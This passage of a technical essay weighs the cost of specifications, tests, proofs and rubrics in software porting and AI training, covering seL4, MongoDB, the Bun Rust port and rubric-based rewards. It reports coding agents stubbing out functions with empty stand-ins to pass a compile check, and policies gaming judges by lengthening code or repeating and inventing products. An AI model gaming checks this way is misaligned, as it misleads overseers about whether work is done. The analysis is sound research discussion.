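The size of a change did not reliably predict the effort needed to verify it. The reply permissions needed little code, but the kernel had to create and delete them in the middle of other operations, which broke assumptions that many existing proofs relied on. Verifying the kernel again took 17 percent of the original proof effort. However, a verified kernel needs no fixes for implementation bugs, which are a common reason for changing software.

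New hardware also requires new proof work. The seL4 Foundation has announced that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors are complete, years after the team finished those for an older Arm design.

### One model for two programs at MongoDB

The database company MongoDB avoided most of the work of a proof by deriving tests from a formal specification. Its Realm Sync product let an application change its own copy of data while offline and merge the changes with a server's copy later. The application and the server originally shared C++ code. When the company decided to rewrite the server in Go, the C++ and Go versions had to resolve conflicting changes in exactly the same way.

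*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) reports that one engineer specified the rules for merging changes to arrays in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the permitted steps between them. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state, then checked the cases in which three clients each make one change to a three-element array. Another program turned the results into 4,913 tests. In one test, a client replaces the last element of [1, 2, 3] with 4 while another deletes the middle element, and both must end up with [1, 4].

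The specification took two weeks and the test generator another two. The 36 existing handwritten tests covered 21 percent of the branches in the relevant C++ code, random testing covered 92 percent after about 8 million runs, and the generated tests covered every branch. The model checker also exposed a bug that random testing had missed, in which merging a "swap" with a "move" never finished. The team decided to leave the swap operation out of the Go server.

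The specification required all clients to hold the same array after merging their changes. Merge rules that always emptied the array would satisfy this, just as an empty list satisfies the sorting postcondition if the output need not contain the same elements as the input. The engineer avoided this problem by copying the merge rules from the existing C++ code, and the generated tests confirmed that the copy was accurate. If the C++ code merged two changes in a way that was consistent across clients but that users disliked, the tests would therefore require the Go server to do the same.

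The four weeks of work served two programs, and rerunning the tests after a change takes little work. But a specification can stop being useful. A later post by Davis, *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, carries a notice that the company has since retired some of the features described in the post.

In a second project at MongoDB, engineers tried to reuse the same work across many specifications, but the project failed. The company already had TLA+ specifications for parts of its main database server. The engineers wanted to record the server's behavior during existing tests and check the recordings against these specifications. They expected the first specification to take a lot of work and later ones to take little.

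After two engineers had worked for 10 weeks, only one handwritten test had produced a recording that passed. They had added or changed 252 of the specification's 345 lines because it left out details of the real server. They estimated that the next specification would take nearly as much work, since it described different parts of the server's state and they could reuse little of the recording code. In the cost model, this means a large *S* had barely reduced *f*, though this was a forecast because they canceled the project before trying another specification. In *Yet more code conformance checking*, Maric (2025) reports using a similar technique on other software, with a reusable library for making the recordings, so the difficulty may be specific to large systems not designed for such checks.

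The newsletter post *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* offers an explanation for the difference between the two projects. Specifications are short because they omit most of what a program does, and tying one to a particular program requires adding much of that detail back. The merge rules were simple and predictable enough for the specification to stay close to the code. Tests also tie a specification to a program more loosely than proof or generated code does, because many different programs can pass the same tests.

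### Porting Bun to Rust

The largest example involving AI is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), explains how he used coding agents to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust. His account is detailed, but he is not a neutral observer. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

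Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they ran Bun from the outside and did not depend on the language of its source code. They could therefore serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that every implementation of an interface should pass. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million individual checks. They covered ordinary functions, memory leaks, reloading a web page after repeated edits, and heavy loads such as starting about 10,000 processes.

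About 64 agents at a time worked for 11 days. The complete test suite then passed on every platform, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test. The model usage before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. That excludes Sumner's own time and the test suite, which the team had already built for the Zig version. Sumner estimates three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

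The code also had to meet standards besides the suite. Sumner spent about three hours with the model working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and gave the agents the result as a written guide. Two reviewing agents compared each piece of new code with the original. These reviews mattered because weaker checks were easy to satisfy. When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds.

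Although the suite passed, the port introduced 19 known regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one necessary step was inside a debugging check, and Rust removes such checks from the version users receive, so page reloading worked in the developers' version but failed in some users' projects. Another mistake cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects reached. Bun also crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes.

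At least one test erred in the other direction, by treating a limitation of the old Zig version of Bun as a requirement. The Zig version ran out of memory for nested calls when it read a file with 25,000 nested tables, so the test required an error. The Rust version needed less of this memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

After the merge, the team did 11 rounds of security review and began feeding random inputs to Bun's parsers. The 100 billion runs so far have led to about 15 fixes. This later work should also count as part of the effort of the port. Rust's compiler also checks memory safety in all code outside the 4 percent marked "unsafe", while the old tests could check it only in the cases they ran.

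The other ports by coding agents are either much smaller, like the versions of whenwords, or less successful. *The Mechanics of Autonomous Software Translation* (Keles, 2026) discusses Cursor's web browser and a C compiler that a team of Claude agents wrote. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel but failed on "Hello World", a much simpler program. Keles suspects that the checking systems or the budgets were inadequate, rather than the models. Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues likewise argue in *MATCHFIXAGENT* that existing test suites are often too weak to judge translated code and lead to false claims of equivalence. Bun may therefore be a favorable case, since few projects have more than a million checks that work in any language.

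### An old implementation as the standard

A project with few tests can still use the old program as the standard. In differential testing, the developer runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and investigates any difference in their outputs. The developer doesn't have to specify the correct outputs, because the old program supplies them.

The developer still has to choose the inputs. Suppose a new sorting program wrongly drops repeated numbers, and the developer compares it with the old one on 10,000 random lists of ten numbers. If the numbers range from 1 to a million, there is a 64 percent chance that no list contains a repeat and the two programs agree every time. If they range from 1 to 10, almost every list contains a repeat and the fault appears at once. Keles writes that evidence of equivalence is only as strong as the test inputs, and that developers mostly compare outputs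 because speed and security are harder to compare.

Keles describes the cost of a translation roughly as follows, where the harness is the system that generates inputs, runs both programs and reports differences to the model:

```
translation cost  ≈  (cost per iteration) x (iterations until good enough)
                     + (harness engineering + oversight)
```

Better models should need fewer iterations, which reduces the first line. The second line is mostly specification work, though it isn't called that. On this account, a translation saves effort if the total is less than the effort of porting the program by hand. That is most likely when the old program is easy to run on many inputs and people want to keep its behavior.

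People translating a program may not want to keep all of its behavior. Keles gives the example of a JavaScript function that returns *a* + *b*, which a programmer might translate into a Rust function that adds two integers. But the original also joins text and accepts many other kinds of value, so an exact translation is much longer and harder to read. Somebody has to decide which of these uses matter, and they can't tell from the old program. Keles expects the problem to be worse for libraries than for complete applications, because libraries must accept whatever values other programs pass to them.

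Testing a new program against an old one also gives misleading results wherever the old one is wrong. Sumner says the next release of Bun, the first in Rust, fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. A strict comparison of the two releases would report each visible fix as a fault in the new version, and a person would have to separate the intended differences from the mistakes.

The original program already solves the problem, so a copy is worth producing only if it differs in some useful way. For Bun the useful difference was mainly memory safety, and for MongoDB it was having a server in Go. Comparing the copy with the original can show that everything else is unchanged, but evidence for the improvement has to come from elsewhere, such as Rust's compiler.

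### When somebody asks for new behavior

MongoDB and Bun each had an existing program that already did most of what the new one should do, earlier work to reuse (C++ merge rules or a large test suite), and more than one implementation to check. New behavior has no existing program to define it and no earlier work to reuse, so the saving depends on how much of the old specification still applies and how many implementations will share the addition.

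Changing a sorting specification from ascending to descending order reverses one inequality in the postcondition and leaves the permutation clause unchanged. The revised postcondition still applies to every sorting program, but each program needs a small change and a revised proof. Requiring stability adds a clause. Merge sort usually satisfies this clause already but still needs a proof, while a typical quicksort needs a different design.

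MongoDB's specification would have been harder to extend. Realm Sync had 19 operations and a rule for merging each pair, including an operation with another of its own kind, for a total of 190 rules. A twentieth operation would need 20 more rules, and a twenty-first would need 21. The work would be lighter than it sounds because about three-quarters of the existing rules were trivial, and the test generator could produce new tests for both languages. Still, each new operation would take more work to specify than the one before, and only two programs would share the specification.

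Specifying new behavior takes the least effort per implementation when many implementations need it at the same time. For example, participants in the cryptocurrency network Ethereum run several independently written programs that must follow the same rules. SPECA's *Why we went spec-driven* describes a tool that uses a language model to turn a written specification into conditions that code should satisfy. For an Ethereum upgrade called Fusaka, the tool's developer applied the same conditions to ten implementations. The developer acknowledges that the method fails if the specification is missing or wrong, and that it struggles with vague instructions such as "handle appropriately".

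The more programs implement a specification, the less it costs per program. Suppose that specifying and validating a new feature costs $10,000, and adding it to one program costs $4,000. The specification then adds $1,000 per program if ten programs implement the feature, but $10,000 if only one does, which is more than twice the cost of adding the feature.

The Bun team has stopped releasing the Zig version, so a test for a new feature will check only the Rust version and its successors. The existing tests remain useful because they can show when a new feature breaks an old one, which might otherwise take a person many hours to discover. But neither those tests nor the Zig version can show whether the new feature itself is correct.

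Specifying a new feature in seL4 would probably take less effort than the proofs it requires. The work on interrupts and memory added many new invariants, and the team had to prove that every kernel operation preserved them, even the unchanged ones. If automated tools can repair most of those proofs, people will still have to decide what the new feature should do and whether the specification describes it correctly.

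## Rubrics for one prompt and rubrics shared across prompts

Many outputs, such as medical advice, research summaries and web page designs, need a rubric because no test suite or proof covers most of what people want from them. A criterion such as "contains no factual errors" applies to every prompt but leaves the judge to supply the facts. A criterion that names the right dose of a drug may apply to only one patient. The work a rubric takes therefore depends largely on how much of it somebody must write anew for each prompt.

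### How a rubric becomes a score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. A formula puts the full correction at 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too fast can cause complications.

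The table applies shortened versions of five of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the full correction from the patient's data and recommends giving all 780 mEq, with no warning. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of correcting too fast, but shows no calculation and mentions none of the patient's data.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
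|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full correction | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Warns about correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

A language model acting as judge reads the answer and gives each criterion a 1 or a 0. The score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight, so that prompts with different numbers of criteria have comparable scores:

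```
score  =  (sum of weights of criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

A:  1.7 / 4.3  =  0.40
B:  2.6 / 4.3  =  0.60
```

Answer A recommends five times the right dose but still gets 40 percent of the credit. The instructions for writing these rubrics define an essential criterion as one an answer must meet to be valid, but a weighted sum does not enforce that. Giving zero to any answer that misses an essential criterion would reject A, but it would also reject B, which is a safe answer to the question the user asked.

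A rubric can also use negative weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software in which a mistake subtracts from the sum, the sum is divided by the total of the positive weights, and the score cannot fall below zero. If leaving out the warning subtracts 0.9, A scores 0.8/3.4, or 24 percent, and B scores 50 percent. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10, with no arithmetic.

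This rubric can score any number of answers to the same question. If the patient in the next question weighs 80 kilograms, the full correction becomes 960 mEq, and someone must decide whether 150 mEq is still the right first dose. A question about kidney stones needs entirely different criteria.

### What people have to write

HealthBench (2025) is a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, for which clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. If each criterion took a clinician five minutes at $100 an hour, writing them all would take 4,000 hours and cost $400,000, or $80 per conversation, before anyone checked the result. These rates are invented, but they suggest why few organizations could write such rubrics for every prompt in a large training set.

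ResearcherBench, which tests AI systems that search and summarize scientific literature, has fewer prompts and longer rubrics. Experienced AI researchers designed 931 criteria for its 65 questions and weighted each criterion from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). The next table compares these two sets with RiceChem, a set of college chemistry questions, and with web design tasks from the Qwen Team. The last column gives the number of answers to each prompt in one study that used the rubrics.

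| Rubric set | Prompts | Criteria | Criteria per prompt | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | about 48,000 | about 10 | at least 16 |
| ResearcherBench | 65 | 931 | 14.3 | 3 |
| RiceChem | 4 | 27 | 6.8 | 310 |
| Qwen web design | 671 | about 17,400 | 25.9 | 8 |

RiceChem is the clearest case of a rubric being worth the work of writing it. Its 27 criteria cover exam answers from about 300 students per question. Every student needs a grade, so all 1,240 graded answers are delivered outputs in the sense used earlier. The ResearcherBench rubrics took far more writing per question. When Rao and Callison-Burch used them to compare three research systems, each rubric scored only three answers, although it can also score later systems.

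Judge models can give bad verdicts even with a good rubric. On RiceChem, a judge model matched the human graders on 78.0 percent of individual criteria, and on 80.7 percent after seeing five graded examples. An older, smaller model trained on human-graded answers reached 86.8 percent. On ResearcherBench, two judge models disagreed on 21.5 percent of individual verdicts, and on 27.9 percent of those for criteria that called for critical analysis.

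### Ranking models and judging one answer

The Qwen Team's rubrics show that the same criteria can be adequate for one purpose and poor for another. The team's paper, *The Verification Horizon*, describes 671 tasks in which a model builds a web page or application. The largest share of the criteria, 37.7 percent, concerns whether the page works, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. A judge model reads the code and looks at screenshots. The team reports that well-designed rubrics also made human evaluators agree more often, partly because they were less swayed by pages that looked impressive but did not work.

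The team scored eight models this way and compared the resulting ranking with one based on human judgments. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.81 with one judge and 0.905 with another. Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs, was 0.714 and 0.786, meaning that the judges put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did.

Agreement on individual comparisons was much lower. The team reports "battle agreement" of 34 to 41 percent over 15,698 comparisons, apparently meaning how often the judge and the human evaluators gave the same verdict on two models' outputs. If a tie was a third possible verdict, random guessing would agree about a third of the time. Errors on single tasks can cancel out across 671 tasks, so a judge can rank models well while often being wrong about which of two pages is better. Someone choosing a page to publish needs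 accurate individual comparisons, and so does a training algorithm that compares attempts at one task.

Some of the errors occur because a screenshot does not show the judge whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad entry. When the team used judges of this kind as the reward, the policy learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. The team then built a judge that plans clicks and other actions, runs them in a real browser and scores a recording of what happens. With this judge, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher. A better rubric would not have fixed the problem, because the earlier judges could not check some of the criteria they already had.

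### Specific and generic criteria in training

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written for individual prompts with one rubric shared by all prompts, training models on both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with the same algorithm as DeepSeek-R1, sampling 16 answers to each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The medical training set had about 20,000 prompts, each with its own rubric of 7.5 criteria on average. A stronger model wrote each of these rubrics from a reference answer. A second set of similar size covered science.

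The generic rubric applied the same four criteria to every prompt with equal weight. The criteria were that the answer be free of factual errors, cover all essential parts of the question, be concise and meet the user's practical needs. Two further versions used no rubric. In both, the judge rated the answer from 1 to 10, but in only one did it read the reference answer first.

Prompt-specific rubrics with a single overall rating gave the best results. Compared with the plain 1-to-10 rating, they raised the HealthBench score by up to 31 percent in relative terms, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7 percent. The generic rubric did worse than the specific ones because, according to Gunjal and colleagues, it misses what a particular prompt requires and the common mistakes in answers to it.

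This comparison favors the specific rubrics because the model that wrote them had seen the reference answers, while the judge applying the four generic criteria had not. Some of the specific rubrics' advantage may come from those answers, which could have helped that judge too.

A second experiment partly separates these effects. The researchers set aside 1,000 HealthBench prompts for testing and trained on about 3,500 others, which had both clinicians' rubrics and reference answers.

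| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Specific rubric, written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Specific rubric, written by clinicians | 34.8% |
| Specific rubric, written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

Specific criteria raised the score by 8.1 points over the plain rating, even without a reference answer. Writing them from a reference answer added another 3.9 points. The paper describes its weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points. On these figures, a rubric without a reference helped about as much as a reference without a rubric, and using both helped more.

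The clinicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from a reference answer. The paper reports both 35.9 and 37.2 percent for what appears to be the same setup, so the 1.1-point difference between the two kinds of rubric is too small to show which is better. The result suggests that an expert can write one good answer instead of ten criteria and have a model write the criteria from it. This may save time, but the expert still has to write an answer for every prompt. That makes the method more useful for training than for getting an answer, since whoever writes the reference answer already has one.

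The HealthBench results are also somewhat circular. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so a model that had learned to produce answers this judge scores highly would look better than it was. This problem affects the multiple-choice results less, and the gains there were smaller.

Other comparisons in the paper suggest ways to make rubrics cheaper. Removing the importance labels did not lower the HealthBench score, so a lab might not need experts to tune weights. Keeping only the essential criteria made the rubrics much shorter and lowered the score modestly, from 37.2 to 34.9 percent. Specific rubrics also helped more when the judge was cheap. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, the trained model scored 26.7 percent with rubrics and 22.0 percent without them, a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 2.6 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. A lab can therefore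 recover part of what it spends on a rubric by using a cheaper judge.

### A general rubric from 70 comparisons

The four generic criteria were short and untuned, so their poor performance doesn't prove that a shared rubric must be weak. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find a better shared rubric automatically. Their method, Auto-Rubric, starts from preference pairs, each with two responses to a prompt and a record of which one people preferred.

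For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the preference. A judge then applies them to the same pair. If it picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. This produces many overlapping criteria, so the next step selects a small set that covers as much ground as possible. The method turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scores a set of *m* criteria by its "coding rate":

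```
coding rate  =  1/2 log det( I + G / (0.25 m) )
```

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *G* is a table of how similar each pair of criteria is, with 1 for identical meanings and 0 for unrelated ones. A single criterion has a coding rate of about 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. At each step, the method adds the criterion that raises the rate most.

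Xie and colleagues processed the pairs in batches of ten and stopped after 70, when new batches no longer added enough. They organized the resulting criteria, about 60 in all, into five groups: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, completeness, and faithfulness to context. They then used this one rubric on every prompt in four benchmarks that test whether a judge can identify the better response.

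On RewardBench2, one of the four, the rubric raised the accuracy of a judge with 8 billion parameters from 74.4 to 80.9 percent. A model of the same size trained specifically for judging, on 26 million preference pairs, scored 78.2 percent. The rubric took very little data to create, and applying it to each prompt takes almost no additional resources. But another specially trained model of similar size scored 86.5 percent, so the rubric does not replace training in general. An earlier method of extracting principles from preferences reached 79.7 percent with the same judge, which suggests that the selection method matters less than having explicit criteria.

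Using the rubric also takes more computation than you would expect from the small amount of data it requires. On RewardBench2, the judge considered each case ten times and took a majority vote. The researchers distinguish the computation needed once to learn the rubric from the computation needed for these votes, which does not fall as the rubric is reused.

With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the rubric raised accuracy by 8.8 points on factual questions but by only 0.6 points on mathematics. It tells the judge to verify names, numbers and dates but contains no facts about any prompt, so the judge must already know them for this to help. A weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, improved by only 1.6 points on RewardBench2, from 43.8 to 45.4 percent. Xie and colleagues describe their rubric as multiplying a judge's ability rather than substituting for it, and warn that criteria learned from general conversation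 may miss the details of specialized fields.

A new kind of output can also require a new general rubric. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) learned a single weighted set of criteria for generated images from 256 preference pairs. Tested with three judges on a benchmark of image comparisons, it was right 62.4 to 71.4 percent of the time. Their adaptation of Auto-Rubric to images scored 57.0 to 63.8 percent, although they may have adapted the competing method less carefully than they developed their own. Even so, 256 comparisons is a small amount of work for a rubric that applies to every image prompt.

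Image prompts suit a general rubric because the user has usually already listed what the picture should contain. One prompt was for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. A criterion such as "shows every object the prompt describes, in the right position" is general, but it becomes a specific requirement when combined with this prompt. In the bicarbonate question, however, the user does not know the right dose, so a general instruction to follow the prompt cannot supply it.

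### Two levels in one score

A rubric can combine a shared list with criteria for the prompt. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, use this approach at Amazon. They calculate a separate score for each list and add the two with fixed weights:

```
reward  =  0.3 x (score on global criteria)  +  0.7 x (score on query-level criteria)
```

In one of their examples, a shopper wants a lightweight laptop for college for under $800. Two global criteria, which apply to every request, are that the assistant must not invent products (weight 3) and should format its answer clearly (weight 2). The query-level criteria are that every laptop costs under $800 (3) and weighs under 4 pounds (3), and that the answer explains why each suits a student (2), offers two or three choices (2) and mentions any discounts (1).

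Suppose one answer recommends real laptops and meets every criterion except formatting and discounts. It scores 3/5 on the global list and 10/11 on the query-level list, for a reward of 0.82. Another answer invents a laptop but is well formatted and claims the right price, weight and so on. It scores 2/5 and 11/11, which also gives 0.82. With query-level criteria alone, the second answer would score higher, 1.0 to 0.91, so adding the global list removes its advantage but doesn't rank it below the first.

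Zhang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on 3,000 requests and tested it on 200 others. They used a judge model with an expert's guidelines to rate how helpful the answers were, and counted repeated recommendations and invented product identifiers.

| Reward | Helpfulness | Repeated recommendations | Invented identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks only | 55.1 | 2.8% | 11.3% |
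| Global criteria only | 58.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Query-level criteria only | 67.6 | 13.2% | 29.5% |
| Both | 67.8 | 1.6% | 7.7% |

Nearly all of the gain in helpfulness came from the query-level criteria. They also made the assistant much less reliable, because it could satisfy a criterion such as "offers two or three choices" by repeating a product or making one up. Adding five global criteria aimed at these problems largely fixed them. Helpfulness barely changed on this measure and fell by one or two points on two others. The benchmark is private and the results come from one company, but the side effects are large enough that they are probably not due to chance.

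The five global criteria also took far less writing effort per use. The training settings imply about one pass through the 3,000 requests, with 32 answers to each. Each query-level rubric therefore applied to a few dozen answers, while the global criteria applied to about 100,000. In a separate experiment on following instructions, each rubric applied to only about eight answers.

Sharing criteria across prompts does not reduce the judging each output needs. The judge evaluates each criterion in a separate call, so five global criteria added about half a million calls in that run. Adding 13 more global criteria reduced invented identifiers further, to 5.5 percent, but Zhang and colleagues left them out of the main experiments because of the extra calls.

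Writing criteria for each prompt does not always help, either. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on ordinary, open-ended requests, each with its own rubric, and its score on a benchmark of difficult prompts fell from 71.0 to 68.6. A request like "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for a short list of specific criteria to cover. The researchers therefore rewrote each request as a narrower question with a definite answer, and the score rose to 76.5.

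The rewriting had to be careful. One user had asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A simple rewrite was a question about the upper limit in a particular medical guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so they would have provided no training signal. A better rewrite included an athlete's test result and the question of how a doctor should interpret it. On 10 of its 13 criteria, some answers passed and others failed. A lab can change its training questions to make them easier to grade, but a company has to work with the questions its customers ask.

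### Which mistakes each kind of criterion misses

Zhang and colleagues distinguish criteria that contain the knowledge needed to apply them from those that rely on the judge's own knowledge. For example, a judge applying "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" only has to look for that explanation. If the criterion is instead "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands", a judge who is wrong about the science will accept a wrong answer. Four judge models' agreement with a fifth averaged 0.72 on the first kind and 0.61 on the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were of the second kind.

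A general criterion can also have a flaw that affects every prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one set of six criteria on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge applying the length criterion recognized 70 percent of the answers that were too short but only 14 percent of those that were too long. If a lab used this criterion as a reward, a policy could make all its answers longer with little risk of a penalty. As with a flaw in a shared test suite, correcting the criterion once would improve grading on every prompt.

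Specific criteria more often reject good answers that their author did not anticipate. When a prompt asked for a form for editing a user profile, the model that wrote QUBRIC's rubrics required a method named `getErrorMessage()` and a particular list of data fields, neither of which the prompt mentioned. The SWE-bench tests that required unmentioned function names had the same flaw. Specific criteria also omit problems that nobody thinks to mention for a particular prompt, such as recommending the same product twice.

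Neither kind can therefore simply replace the other, and a two-level rubric catches more mistakes than either list alone. But it saves work on each new prompt only for the criteria that can move to the shared list. Zhang and colleagues classified the criteria from 50 of their original requests and found that 91 percent were specific to the request, or 86 percent after rewriting. If HealthBench's rubrics were similar and cost $80 per conversation, as in the invented example, moving all the general criteria to a shared list would cut that to between $69 and $73. The true saving could be larger, because Zhang and colleagues designed their method to produce specific criteria.

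A lab can save more by leaving facts out of the rubric and relying on the judge to know them. In the cost model, this lowers the per-task cost *f* but raises the expected loss *L* from wrong verdicts. This is worthwhile when judges are reliable and mistakes do little harm, which may be true of everyday factual questions. For drug doses, paying an expert to put the facts in the rubric may cost less than the errors would.

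Some rubrics can be shared only among closely related prompts. In the bicarbonate rubric, a program could insert each new patient's weight and blood values and recalculate the full correction, so one criterion would work for every question of this type. A clinician would still have to decide when 150 mEq is a safe first dose, perhaps by writing a rule that covers most patients. Writing that rule would take longer than choosing one dose, so it would save time only if enough later questions were about the same treatment.

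## How specifications age as models and tasks change

A shared specification is worth the work of writing it only if it stays useful for long enough. As it ages, it can lose discrimination, which means that nearly all candidates pass or nearly all fail, so it is little help in choosing between them. It can also lose validity if its results stop matching what people want.

A specification can stop separating programs without becoming wrong. Once every model can sort numbers, the sorting postcondition from earlier correctly accepts every candidate. A specification can also become wrong while it still separates some programs from others. Suppose a company starts sorting Swedish surnames, and the postcondition's ordering clause compares letters by their Unicode numbers. Swedish dictionaries put å before ä, but ä has the lower number, so the postcondition rejects the programs Swedish users want.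 Statisticians call this kind of change distribution shift, meaning that the inputs or users differ from those its writers had in mind.

A lab that has lost discrimination needs harder tasks, while one that has lost validity has to repair the specification or stop trusting it.

### When every attempt gets the same score

DeepSeek's formula compares each rollout's reward with its group's average. If eight rollouts all pass or all fail, every difference is zero and the group does not affect the policy. If seven pass and one fails, each pass gets an advantage of 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65.

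If a policy passes a task with probability *p*, then *n* independent rollouts all get the same score with probability *pⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

| Pass rate | Groups of 16 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3% | almost none |
| 90% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 85% | 53% |

The 70 percent pass rate for discarding tasks seems to come from only one of Barber and Denain's interviewees and is not a documented standard. Tasks at that rate still provide a training signal, because nearly every group of rollouts has mixed results. A likely reason to discard them anyway is that the policy would learn more from the same number of rollouts on a harder task.

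Retiring a task early makes each rollout more expensive. A $500 task costs $1.56 per rollout if the lab uses it for five runs of 64 rollouts, but $3.91 if the lab drops it after two runs.

Tasks can also become more useful with time. The same passage in Barber and Denain suggests mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, because the policy may begin to solve the 0 percent tasks after some training. A lab can therefore keep a task that is too hard today. The risk is that the task is impossible, and one founder wanted a second person to solve such a task without help before accepting it.

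### A shared pool of criteria that changes during training

*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks its rubrics for both kinds of ageing while a policy trains. The policy is a search agent, a model that answers a question by searching the web several times and combining the results. Its ordinary reward measures how many words the final answer shares with a reference answer. Several attempts at one question often get the same reward, even if the model searched efficiently in some and repeated itself in others, so ARBOR adds a score for how the model searched.

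New criteria come from comparing attempts. The policy makes eight attempts at each question. When their answers differ in quality, an outside language model compares the best attempt with the worst and with the runner-up, and drafts criteria that might explain the difference. Its instructions restrict it to search behavior, because the ordinary reward already covers the answer. ARBOR then scores the eight attempts with each draft and admits the draft if it meets two conditions:

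```
variance of the draft's scores across the attempts         >=  0.05
correlation between the draft's scores and answer quality  >=  0
```

The first condition tests discrimination. The second is a weak test of validity, because a draft passes it even when its scores are unrelated to answer quality.

Once eight drafts accumulate, the outside model merges them into general criteria. In one case, a draft was to search for a person under the standard form of the name, and another was to confirm the person's identity before looking up a date of death. The merged criterion is for the agent to identify the right person or thing precisely before searching for facts about it. ARBOR drops near-duplicates and keeps at most six criteria in the shared pool.

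The outside model scores each group on two criteria from the pool. The first is the one whose scores have correlated best with answer quality so far, and the second rotates among the next best. For each criterion, the model compares pairs of attempts and marks each comparison as a win, a loss or a tie.

ARBOR retires a criterion if its scores show little variance more than five times in a row, or if they correlate negatively with answer quality over its whole period of use. A new criterion can also replace an old one when the pool is full. ARBOR first removes the one whose scores vary least, provided it has been in use long enough to be measured fairly.

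The search score has little weight, but it can determine the whole update when all the answers earn the same reward. Suppose eight answers each earn a reward of 1, and four get a search score of 0.75 while the other four get 0.25. ARBOR subtracts the average score, cuts negative results to a quarter and multiplies everything by 0.1. The rewards become 1.025 and about 0.994. Dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek does, turns this small difference into advantages of 1 and −1. An unreliable judge would therefore do the most harm in groups with equal rewards, which are the groups ARBOR is meant to help.

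ARBOR reduced the share of groups with identical rewards from 40.7 to 23.4 percent for the model with 8 billion parameters. It helped most where every answer was wrong, cutting those groups from 14.3 to 5.6 percent. Groups with all answers right fell only from 23.5 to 16.2 percent, probably because the criteria came from contrasts between success and failure. A question can therefore stay useful a little longer after the correctness of the answers stops distinguishing them.

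### How much the reuse was worth

Liu and colleagues compared ARBOR with a version that drafted criteria the same way but discarded them after scoring the attempts at one question. Another version used a fixed rubric for each question, adapted from Rubrics as Rewards. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions, as graded by a judge model.

| Training reward | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
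|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 55.6% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| Answer and fixed rubric | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.7% |
| Answer and criteria used once | 58.6% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| Answer and ARBOR | 59.6% | 61.1% | 62.8% |

Keeping and merging the criteria improved accuracy by 1.0, 2.6 and 2.7 points over discarding them. The 1.0-point gain is doubtful because the four test sets total 725 questions, which puts sampling error alone at a little under two points for each score. Comparing systems on the same questions is more precise than that. On exact matches with the reference answer, the smallest model gained only 0.1 point.

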